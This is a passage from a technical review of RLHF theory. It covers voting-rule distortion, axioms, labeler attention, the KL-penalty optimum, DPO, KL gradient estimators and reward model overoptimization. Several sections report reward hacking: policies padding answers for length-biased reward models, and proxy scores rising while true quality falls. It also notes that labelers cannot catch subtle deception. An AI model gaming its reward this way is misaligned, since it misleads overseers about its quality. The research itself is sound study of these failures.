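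Some distortion is unavoidable, as a case with two responses shows. Let k be 10, so that people almost never make a mistake when the gap in utility is large. Suppose 16% of people give response A a utility of 1 and response B a utility of 0, while the other 84% give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 0.04. The 16% choose A nearly every time. The others barely care, so they choose B only about 60% of the time. Overall, B wins 50.3% of comparisons. But A's average utility is 0.16 and B's is about 0.034, so choosing B gives up almost four-fifths of the achievable utility.

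In this setting, Gölz and colleagues prove that any method that gets one comparison from each person has a distortion of at least about k/2. They compare RLHF with a method that reaches this limit, called Nash learning from human feedback. It skips the reward model and looks directly for a policy whose responses people prefer, at least half the time, to those of any other allowed policy. If two players competing to win the comparison both chose this policy, neither would gain by switching. In the five-person example, the policy always answers blue, since blue beats both other colours. If three options beat each other in a circle by equal margins, it gives each one a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning approximates a voting rule from the 1960s called maximal lotteries.

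| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF | At least about k, at most of order k² | Can grow exponentially in k, or without any bound |

RLHF does much worse once there is a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy can then shift only a limited amount of probability, and the sizes of the fitted scores determine where it goes, whereas without a limit only the top-ranked response matters. The loss in performance can be unbounded when the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, for example because some pairs come up together unusually often.

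All these figures describe worst cases over every possible population, reference policy and KL limit, and no one has measured such distortion in a deployed model. A reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, examines how much the distribution of responses in the comparisons differs from that of the reference policy. If the two distributions match, the average usefulness of an RLHF policy can come close to the maximum. If they differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the difference is extreme. The two papers are compatible if the disastrous cases come mostly from such mismatches. Developers nearly meet the matching condition when they collect comparisons on outputs of the model they are about to train, but may not when they reuse an old dataset from other models.

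### Respecting majorities and unanimous choices

Social choice theorists also judge a voting rule by whether it always satisfies certain properties, called axioms. In the form most of these papers use, majority consistency requires the scores to follow the majority's choice on every pair whenever those choices fit into a single ranking. Pareto optimality requires only that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that some axioms have no clear equivalent in RLHF because a reward model doesn't pick a single winner. Both of these axioms apply to reward models because they concern the order of the scores.

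The five-person example breaks majority consistency. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked why RLHF nevertheless works well in practice. They proved that it respects majorities if only one person labels each pair of responses, which is how developers collect most comparisons.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound when each pair has only one label, because that label counts as the majority. If we draw one of the five people at random for each pair of colours, there is a 36% chance that blue wins both its contests and a 40% chance that red does. The remaining 24% of the time, each colour wins once. The fit follows whatever labels it gets, and these match the population's majorities only 36% of the time. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts labeled by different people. Carrying information between prompts pools these people's choices again,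 which makes the Borda result relevant again.

The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit can score one response above another that every labeler prefers. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how, using the example of one person who values responses at 0.1 times their first feature plus 1 times their second. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), so the person slightly prefers C to B. If the overall size of the weights is capped, the fit puts nearly all of the weight on the first feature, because separating A clearly from the other two lowers the loss much more than ranking B and C correctly. C then scores below B. With several people, disagreements limit the weights without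 an imposed cap, because a large score gap between two responses they disagree about always contradicts somebody and raises the loss.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They also show that Pareto optimality holds for weighted sums of features in an idealised setting where the compared responses differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount, but majority consistency can still fail there.

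According to Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Xiao and colleagues also proposed changing the loss so that it counts only which response the majority prefers in each pair. This loss satisfies both axioms if the reward model can give any response any score. A developer would need several labels per pair to know the majority. A real reward model also has to score responses it has never seen, so it can't set each response's score separately.

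Nasipuri and colleagues instead train a linear reward with an explicit penalty for each majority or unanimous choice it gets wrong. On a dataset of real deliberations with labels from identified people, their method made about 16% fewer such errors than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement is modest, but it shows that the ordinary fit makes avoidable errors of this kind on real preferences as well as in constructed examples.

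### Preferences that no score can represent

Majority preferences can also form a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which each majority is two to one. In a Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one win requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would add up to about 2.08. But score differences around a cycle always add up to zero, so no set of scores can fit all three results.

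This leads to a trade-off. A reward model with a crude representation of responses misses real differences between them. A richer representation captures more of these differences but also creates more cycles that no score can fit. Dong and colleagues proved that a reward model's avoidable error is exactly the sum of the errors from these two sources. When they tested this on people's preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, richer representations reduced the first error and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of richness.

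### What labelers notice and expect

A fit can go wrong even when labelers share the same standard. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models such labelers as having limited attention. In this model, the log-odds of a choice equal the real difference in quality multiplied by the attention the comparison gets, plus a default tendency to favour some responses, such as those in a familiar format. A result near 50–50 can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry formula treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

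Suppose A is the best of three responses, B is second and C is worst. C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority picks the better response in every pair. But B wins 64% of its contests on average and A wins only 60%, so the Borda result implies that the fitted reward model scores B above A. Xing proves that no number of comparisons alone can separate quality from attention and default tendencies. When attention is low, halving it also quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which response is better.

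The extreme case is partial observability, where labelers can't see the relevant difference at all. A labeler who reads two summaries but not the article can't tell which details are invented. In Xing's model, attention to accuracy is then zero, and only the labeler's default tendency affects the choice. If labelers tend to favour specific, confident summaries, the reward model learns to reward those qualities, and you can't tell from how well it fits the labels that accuracy is missing.

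Xing also found more cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena than sampling noise would explain. Either uneven attention or differences in voters' tastes would produce such cycles, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the votes alone. So we have good evidence that a single score doesn't fully fit these votes, but much weaker evidence about why.

Labelers may also use different criteria from those built into the reward model. Christiano and colleagues counted only the reward within each video clip, but one of their referees suspected that people also consider what comes next. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues later proposed the regret model, in which people judge how good each action was compared with the best one available, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterward.

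In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question the assumption of perfect behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe step that leads to a payoff of zero or a risky step that leads to either a win or an equally large loss. Neither step earns any reward itself, so a labeler who counted only the reward in each clip would have no preference. A labeler who expected perfect play would choose the risky step, but this is a mistake if the trained agent then loses more than half the time.

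Dandekar and colleagues found that changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, training usually worked best when labelers had accurate beliefs about what the agent would be able to do. These beliefs matter more when people judge only part of a long task, such as the first few steps of an agent's plan, than when they judge a single chatbot answer, which they see in full.

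### The verdict on each assumption

Theorists confirmed that Bradley–Terry fitting recovers a shared reward when one exists and the comparisons cover the differences that matter. Practitioners also needed three assumptions about the people making the comparisons.

Later work corrected the assumption that one reward function fits everyone. A single score ranks responses by average utility when people's opinions vary by about the same amount on each response, and independently across responses. It can fail to do so when a minority has much more at stake on one topic, or when labelers follow conflicting instructions, as in HH-RLHF. Developers can look for such cases by having several people label the same pairs of responses, but most RLHF datasets don't include multiple labels per pair.

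The assumption of logistic noise was also corrected. The logistic shape is its best-known feature but turned out to matter least, since normally distributed errors would give the same ranking. The ranking requires errors to behave the same way for every response, and neither the choice of curve nor the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for ensures this.

The assumption that labelers see what matters holds for qualities they can notice in the time they have, such as tone or an obvious failure to follow instructions. The assumption fails when a fault is hidden, and collecting more of the same labels does not help. It therefore counts as corrected for ordinary chatbot training and overturned for any safety method that relies on unaided labelers to catch subtle deception or errors they can't check.

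## What does the KL penalty compute, and do training runs compute it?

The KL penalty determines how far a reward model's scores change the policy, whatever the reward model has learned. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which OpenAI's researchers already knew when they applied the penalty to GPT-2. Training runs only approximate that solution, and some popular implementations converge to a different one.

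### The best policy for a given reward

As before, P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give response y. With r(y) for the reward, RLHF looks for the P that maximises

Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The easiest way to solve this is to start with the answer and show that nothing beats it. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

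P\*(y) = Q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln( P\*(y) / Q(y) ) + β ln Z.

If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the Q(y) terms cancel and leave

β ln Z − β KL(P‖P\*).

Z doesn't depend on P, so the policy affects only the second term. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The only optimal policy is therefore P\*.

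Suppose the reference policy gives a good response, with reward 1, 10% of the time and another response, with reward 0, 90% of the time. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the good response's weight by exp(2), or about 7.39, which raises it from 0.1 to 0.739. The other response's weight stays at 0.9, so the good response's new probability is 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45.

| β | Probability of the good response | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
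|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5, the best policy scores 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.25, on the penalised objective. The reference policy scores 0.10. A policy that always gives the good response scores −0.15, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

Under P\*, two responses with the same reward keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference policy, and a response that the reference policy never gives still has probability zero. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The scale of a reward model's scores partly reflects how sharply labelers' choices respond to differences in quality, so the same β can mean a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another.

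This part of the theory was available by 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues published the formula and compared their own training with it. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, using a classifier of positive text as the reward. To estimate the best policy's expected reward, they sampled many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by exp(reward/β).

They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. After 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policies earned clearly less reward than the best policy at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They couldn't make the comparison at larger divergences because estimating the best policy's reward would have taken too many samples.

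### Bayesian inference

The formula for P\* has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by its likelihood (how well it fits the evidence), and rescales. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) stands in for the likelihood, and P\* is the posterior.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that RLHF is better understood as Bayesian inference than as reward maximisation. The objective equals a constant minus β KL(P‖P\*), so maximising it in training means finding the network closest to the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. The equivalence predates their paper. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which reprints the proof, traces it to earlier work that treats control as inference.

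Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, or chooses among several that tie for first place. A model asked for a story a thousand times would tell the same one every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward perfectly captured what people want, so the problem is separate from reward hacking. They concede that someone who wants a summary may need only the best one, but argue that the spread of a model's answers still gives useful information about its uncertainty.

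The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. For example, if a chatbot must never swear, the target could be the reference policy after removing every response that contains a swear word and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A developer could reach it by fine-tuning, or by discarding any response that swears and sampling again. When the result is bad, we can ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

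Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL term accounts for RLHF's success. Reinforcement learning degenerates without it, while a method that minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak applied the same idea of conditioning on preferences to pretraining. He found that training a model from the start to imitate text conditioned on a score for its content worked better than the other methods he tried for using feedback during pretraining.

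The argument about collapse is sound because it follows from the objective. Calling the reward "evidence" is less convincing. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines how much the evidence counts. In RLHF the developer chooses β, and in the example above, the same reward leads to a posterior of 45% or 99.96% depending on that choice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on settings such as β.

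### Preference learning without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in reverse. If every reward has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward, and rearranging the formula gives that reward:

r(y) = β ln( P(y) / Q(y) ) + β ln Z.

This looks useless at first, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and β ln Z is the same for all responses to a prompt. It cancels, leaving

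P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = β ln( P(A)/Q(A) ) − β ln( P(B)/Q(B) ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices under this formula, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

We can check the formula on the earlier example. At β = 0.5, the probability of the good response rose from 0.1 to 0.45 and that of the other fell from 0.9 to 0.55, so the first term is about 0.75 and the second about −0.25. Their difference is 1, which is the original gap in reward and corresponds to people choosing the good response 73% of the time.

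Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the choices nor the best policy. Each DPO update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank wrongly. Training without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

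The equivalence assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO inherits that model's problems when people disagree. DPO also leaves some behaviour undetermined when the data are limited. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it stays the same if both responses become ten times less probable. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared.

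### The most reward that a given KL can buy

The formula also sets a limit on how much reward any method can gain for a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that for any prompt,

gain in average reward = β × ( KL(P\*‖Q) + KL(Q‖P\*) ).

In the example at β = 0.5, average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.45. The two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29 nats, and half their sum is 0.35, which equals the increase in reward, as expected.

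Earlier work had found that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and Korbak and colleagues listed this as something their Bayesian view could not yet explain. The exact result explains it when the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed. The largest possible gain is then σ√(2 × KL), where σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. Real rewards usually aren't normally distributed, in which case the square root is only an approximation or an upper bound.

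A developer can estimate the limit before doing any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the same approach as Ziegler and colleagues, sampling responses from the reference policy, scoring them and reweighting the scores. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, although small values of β needed more. They then compared four methods with the limit on two tasks. A 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses.

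The simplest method, best-of-N, does no training. It samples N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every KL divergence tested. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. GRPO, PPO and DPO all fell well short of the limit, even though the researchers searched widely for good settings and reported the best runs.

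Best-of-N takes far too much computation to replace training, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Choosing the best of 10 responses gives a divergence of at most about 1.4 nats, and choosing the best of 10,000 gives at most about 8.2. Getting close to 8.2 nats requires generating almost 10,000 responses for every prompt and scoring each one with the reward model.

The comparison is weaker evidence against DPO than against PPO and GRPO, because DPO was trained on preference data but judged by the reward model's scores, while PPO and GRPO were trained on those scores. We don't know why PPO and GRPO fell short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that they used fewer samples per prompt than best-of-N, or that the rewards were poorly calibrated. In either case, a developer who measures a policy's KL divergence can't assume that the policy gets as much reward as that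 divergence allows.

### An unbiased estimate with the wrong gradient

Some training runs also don't follow the formula exactly because of how their code applies the penalty. The code estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses. But training also needs the gradient, which describes how the divergence changes when the network's weights change, and an estimate of the divergence that is unbiased (correct on average) can still give a biased gradient.

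The simplest estimator, which programmers call K1, is ln(P(y)/Q(y)) for a sampled response. Another, K3, is

ln( P(y)/Q(y) ) + Q(y)/P(y) − 1.

K3 is also unbiased, but it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. In the earlier two-answer example, where the probability of the confident answer rose from 50% to 90%, K3 is 0.143 for a confident answer and 2.391 for a hedged one, compared with 0.588 and −1.609 for K1. Both estimators average 0.368, the true divergence.

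Suppose we make the confident answer slightly more probable. The true divergence rises at a rate of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 nats per unit of probability, and this rate determines how strongly the penalty should resist the change. But if the software simply differentiates K1 for each sampled answer, the average rate is zero. The confident answer's logarithm rises at a rate of 1/0.9, and the answer comes up 90% of the time, so it contributes 1 to the average. The hedged answer's rate is −1/0.1, and it comes up 10% of the time, so it contributes −1. The penalty therefore only adds noise.

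Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways. The policy's probabilities appear inside the estimator, and they also determine which responses get sampled. Differentiating the estimator captures only the first effect.

A programmer can also subtract β times the estimate from each response's reward, instead of differentiating the estimate as part of the loss. The reinforcement learning algorithm then makes responses with a higher resulting reward more probable. This gives the correct gradient for K1, and Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019. The table shows the gradient for each combination in the two-answer example. A positive number means the penalty pushes the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives the results of training runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah,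 Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

| Estimator | Placement | Gradient in the example (correct value 2.20) | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | −2.25 | Collapse |
| K3 | Loss | 4.44 | Stable |

Putting K3 in the reward has the opposite of its intended effect. It subtracts 2.391 from the reward for the hedged answer, which has become too rare, and only 0.143 for the confident answer, which has become too common. Training therefore makes the hedged answer even rarer.

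K3 in the loss pushes the right way but by the wrong amount. Tang and Munos showed that its gradient belongs to KL(Q‖P), the divergence with the two distributions swapped. When training combines it with a reward, the policy heads for a different optimum:

P(y) = β Q(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the response with reference probability 0.1 and reward 1, this gives 0.59 at β = 0.5, where the intended objective gives 0.45. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.91 instead of 0.9996.

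GRPO made K3 in the loss popular. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method as adding an "unbiased estimator" of the KL divergence directly to the loss. The description is correct, but differentiating an unbiased estimate doesn't necessarily enforce the stated penalty, and the resulting updates don't optimize the objective stated in the report. This form of GRPO often trains well anyway.

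In its original form, GRPO also departs from the formula by dividing rewards by their spread within each group. As a policy concentrates on one answer, the spread shrinks, so the penalty counts for less relative to the reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO converges to are not the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β).

The wrong gradient made little difference when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar reward at each KL divergence. The policy stayed near the reference, where the two directions of KL are almost equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter reference that it started far from. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

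Shah and colleagues also found a difference in ordinary training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with K1 in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests than Qwen trained with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. They attribute the instability they saw to biased gradients, but K3 in the loss also gives biased gradients and training with it stayed stable, which suggests that the direction of the bias matters more than its presence.

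That stability may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that K3 in the loss made training unstable for language models that don't write strictly from left to right. Training was stable with half the square of ln(P(y)/Q(y)), which Tang and Munos had shown to be a biased estimate of the divergence with an unbiased gradient. In the two-answer example, this estimate averages 0.285 when the true divergence is 0.368, but its average gradient matches the true value of 2.20.

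A model produces a response in small pieces of text called tokens. Even a correct gradient for each token can be incomplete, because an early token influences which tokens come later, and so how much divergence builds up over the rest of the response. Tang and Munos found that common open-source code ignores this effect, and that including it reduced the divergence faster when the policies were far apart.

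DeepSeek later changed its method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which multiplies K3 by the ratio between the current policy's probability for a token and its probability under the slightly older policy that generated it. Differentiating this ratio supplies the missing part of the gradient for each token. DeepSeek's engineers had found the old version especially troublesome when the policy gave a token a far lower probability than the reference did. The gradient for such a token could be arbitrarily large, and the noise accumulated and damaged the model's output.

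### Removing the penalty from reasoning training

Many developers avoid these problems by setting β to zero when a program can check the answers. *DAPO* (2025), an openly documented system for training reasoning models, drops the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, whereas RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far. *DAPO* also rewards only the correctness of the final answer, so there is no learned reward model to protect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

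Other experiments favour keeping the penalty. *APO* (2025) describes training models to reason about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on a visual mathematics test for most of the run. Its score then began to fall, while the penalised model's score kept rising. The penalised model also did better on general tests throughout, which suggests that the unpenalised model was losing earlier knowledge.

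In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, but a penalty with β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. They thought the nature of these tasks might be the cause.

The formula for the best policy can't explain why such a tiny penalty helps. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy at β = 0.0001 multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(10,000). That is practically the same policy as with no penalty, so the penalty must help by changing the course of training. One possible reason is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so when every response in a group earns the same reward, only the penalty still pushes the policy in a consistent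 direction.

Shah and colleagues found a similar benefit when the training responses came from versions of the policy that were several updates old, as often happens in large runs that generate text and update weights at the same time. Training was unstable without a penalty, and adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilized it.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how long the benefit lasts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its score on a set of competition problems peaked, then continued training with several values of β, using the peak model as the reference. Without a penalty, the score soon fell, even though the reward on the training problems kept rising. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1 the score held steady, but the model stopped improving.

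Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to a narrowing of the model's methods. If the reference policy solves a problem in two correct ways, each half the time, a policy that always uses the first way has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty subtracts 0.0007 from the reward, compared with the 1 earned for a correct answer. The best policy would still use both methods equally, since they earn the same reward, but the penalty does almost nothing to restore the second method once training has begun to drop it.

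The swapped divergence, KL(Q‖P), would be infinite in this case, because the policy never uses a method that the reference uses half the time. This makes their explanation harder to reconcile with their main experiments, which used K3, an estimator that gives the gradient of the swapped divergence when placed in the loss. K3 probably didn't help because training samples only from the current policy. Once a method has almost disappeared, it rarely appears in the samples, and no estimator can correct for responses that are never sampled. The remedy in *ARMOR* fits this explanation. When Huang and colleagues added a correct solution from the reference policy to each group of training responses, the score stopped falling.

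## Does the KL penalty protect against errors in the reward model?

Developers who adopted the KL penalty as a safeguard assumed that a reward model makes only small errors on responses like the reference policy's, which make up most of the reward model's training data. If so, limiting the KL divergence should limit the harm from reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF.

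### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold-standard" model. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

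The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

d × (a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning, and

d × (a − b d) for best-of-N,

where a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so a policy could move further before its quality fell. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results at about 10 nats. If the reinforcement learning formula holds far enough out, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

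These curves support part of the assumption, because optimizing a flawed proxy did improve the policy at first. But Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty by training with several values of β. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same for every β, so the penalty affected the gold score only as ending the run early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the team left the penalty out of all their other experiments. They warned that the penalty's effects might depend heavily on the training settings.

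Later experiments found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, using β = 0 and four values from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a larger judge, was similar in every run.

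Training with no penalty can still go much worse than training with one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, a judge model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 40.2% of the time, and the KL divergence was 9.2 nats. Without the penalty, the win rate was 7.2% and the divergence was 192.6 nats. This fits the earlier results if the penalty mainly determines where a run stops, since the run without one probably went far past its peak.

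Stopping sooner can also limit improvement. *ODIN* (2024) describes chatbots that learned to write longer answers because their reward model favoured length. A larger β limited the length, but it also kept the policy closer to its starting point and made its answers less likely to win comparisons. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, not the direction of the change.

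### How a policy can gain a huge score at almost no KL

Suppose a response's proxy reward is its true reward plus an error. Kwa and colleagues proved that how well a KL limit protects against these errors depends on how common extreme ones are. If errors are light-tailed, as normally distributed errors are, the probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. If errors are heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, this probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

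Take a heavy-tailed case in which the reference policy gives a response with an error above t with probability 1/t². Errors above one million then have a probability of one in a trillion. Now consider a policy that raises this probability to 0.00001 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is

0.00001 × ln(0.00001 / 0.000000000001) + 0.99999 × ln(0.99999) ≈ 0.00015 nats.

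The average proxy reward rises by at least 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10, and by about 20 if the extreme responses keep their relative frequencies. If the rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy with the same divergence could raise the average by more than √(2 × 0.00015), or about 0.017.

Larger errors add even more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence. Moving one millionth of the probability onto responses with errors above one billion adds at least 1,000 to the average proxy reward and only about 0.00003 nats to the divergence. The divergence grows so little because each response contributes the logarithm of how many times more common it has become, multiplied by its new probability. Making a response ten million times more common therefore adds very little if the response remains rare.

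With heavy-tailed errors, then, some policy gains arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly raise its average, so nearly all the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that optimization fails to raise true reward, not that the policy does harm, though the rare responses could be harmful. A developer who sampled 10,000 responses from the first policy would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the rare ones.

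Such a policy exists, but training may not find it. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using responses the policy samples, and the policy would almost never sample a one-in-a-trillion response. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the KL divergence may well grow instead of shrinking to zero.

They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. In the simplest case, where true reward and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. This is more than practitioners had hoped for, because it implies that true reward never starts to fall.

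### Are real errors light-tailed and independent?

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

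Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The team also measured total scores rather than errors, since nobody knows the true reward of each response.

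The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend. True reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, which would not happen if errors were both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because features that earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. For example, padding makes an answer worse but raises its score from a reward model that favors longer answers. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

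Errors that average zero at every level of quality aren't enough either. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Responses within 1 of the mean have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Without an error, a response has about a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring at least 6. A response of average quality scores that high if its error is at least three standard deviations above zero, which happens about once in 740 times. Selecting for high scores therefore finds mediocre responses with large positive errors, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased.

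Developers can rule out unlimited errors by capping the reward or using one that is already bounded, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the *ODIN* experiments, a well-chosen cap improved results, but a tight one stopped the policy from learning from better responses. A cap can also introduce its own error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to increase very large gains or reduce very large losses.

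### Bounded errors and a weak penalty

Even small, bounded errors can do serious damage when β is small. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact expression for the true reward lost by training on a proxy, which follows from the formula for the best penalised policy. Training on the proxy gives the same policy as training on the true reward, except that each response's probability is multiplied by exp(error/β) and then rescaled. The effect of an error therefore grows exponentially with its size divided by β.

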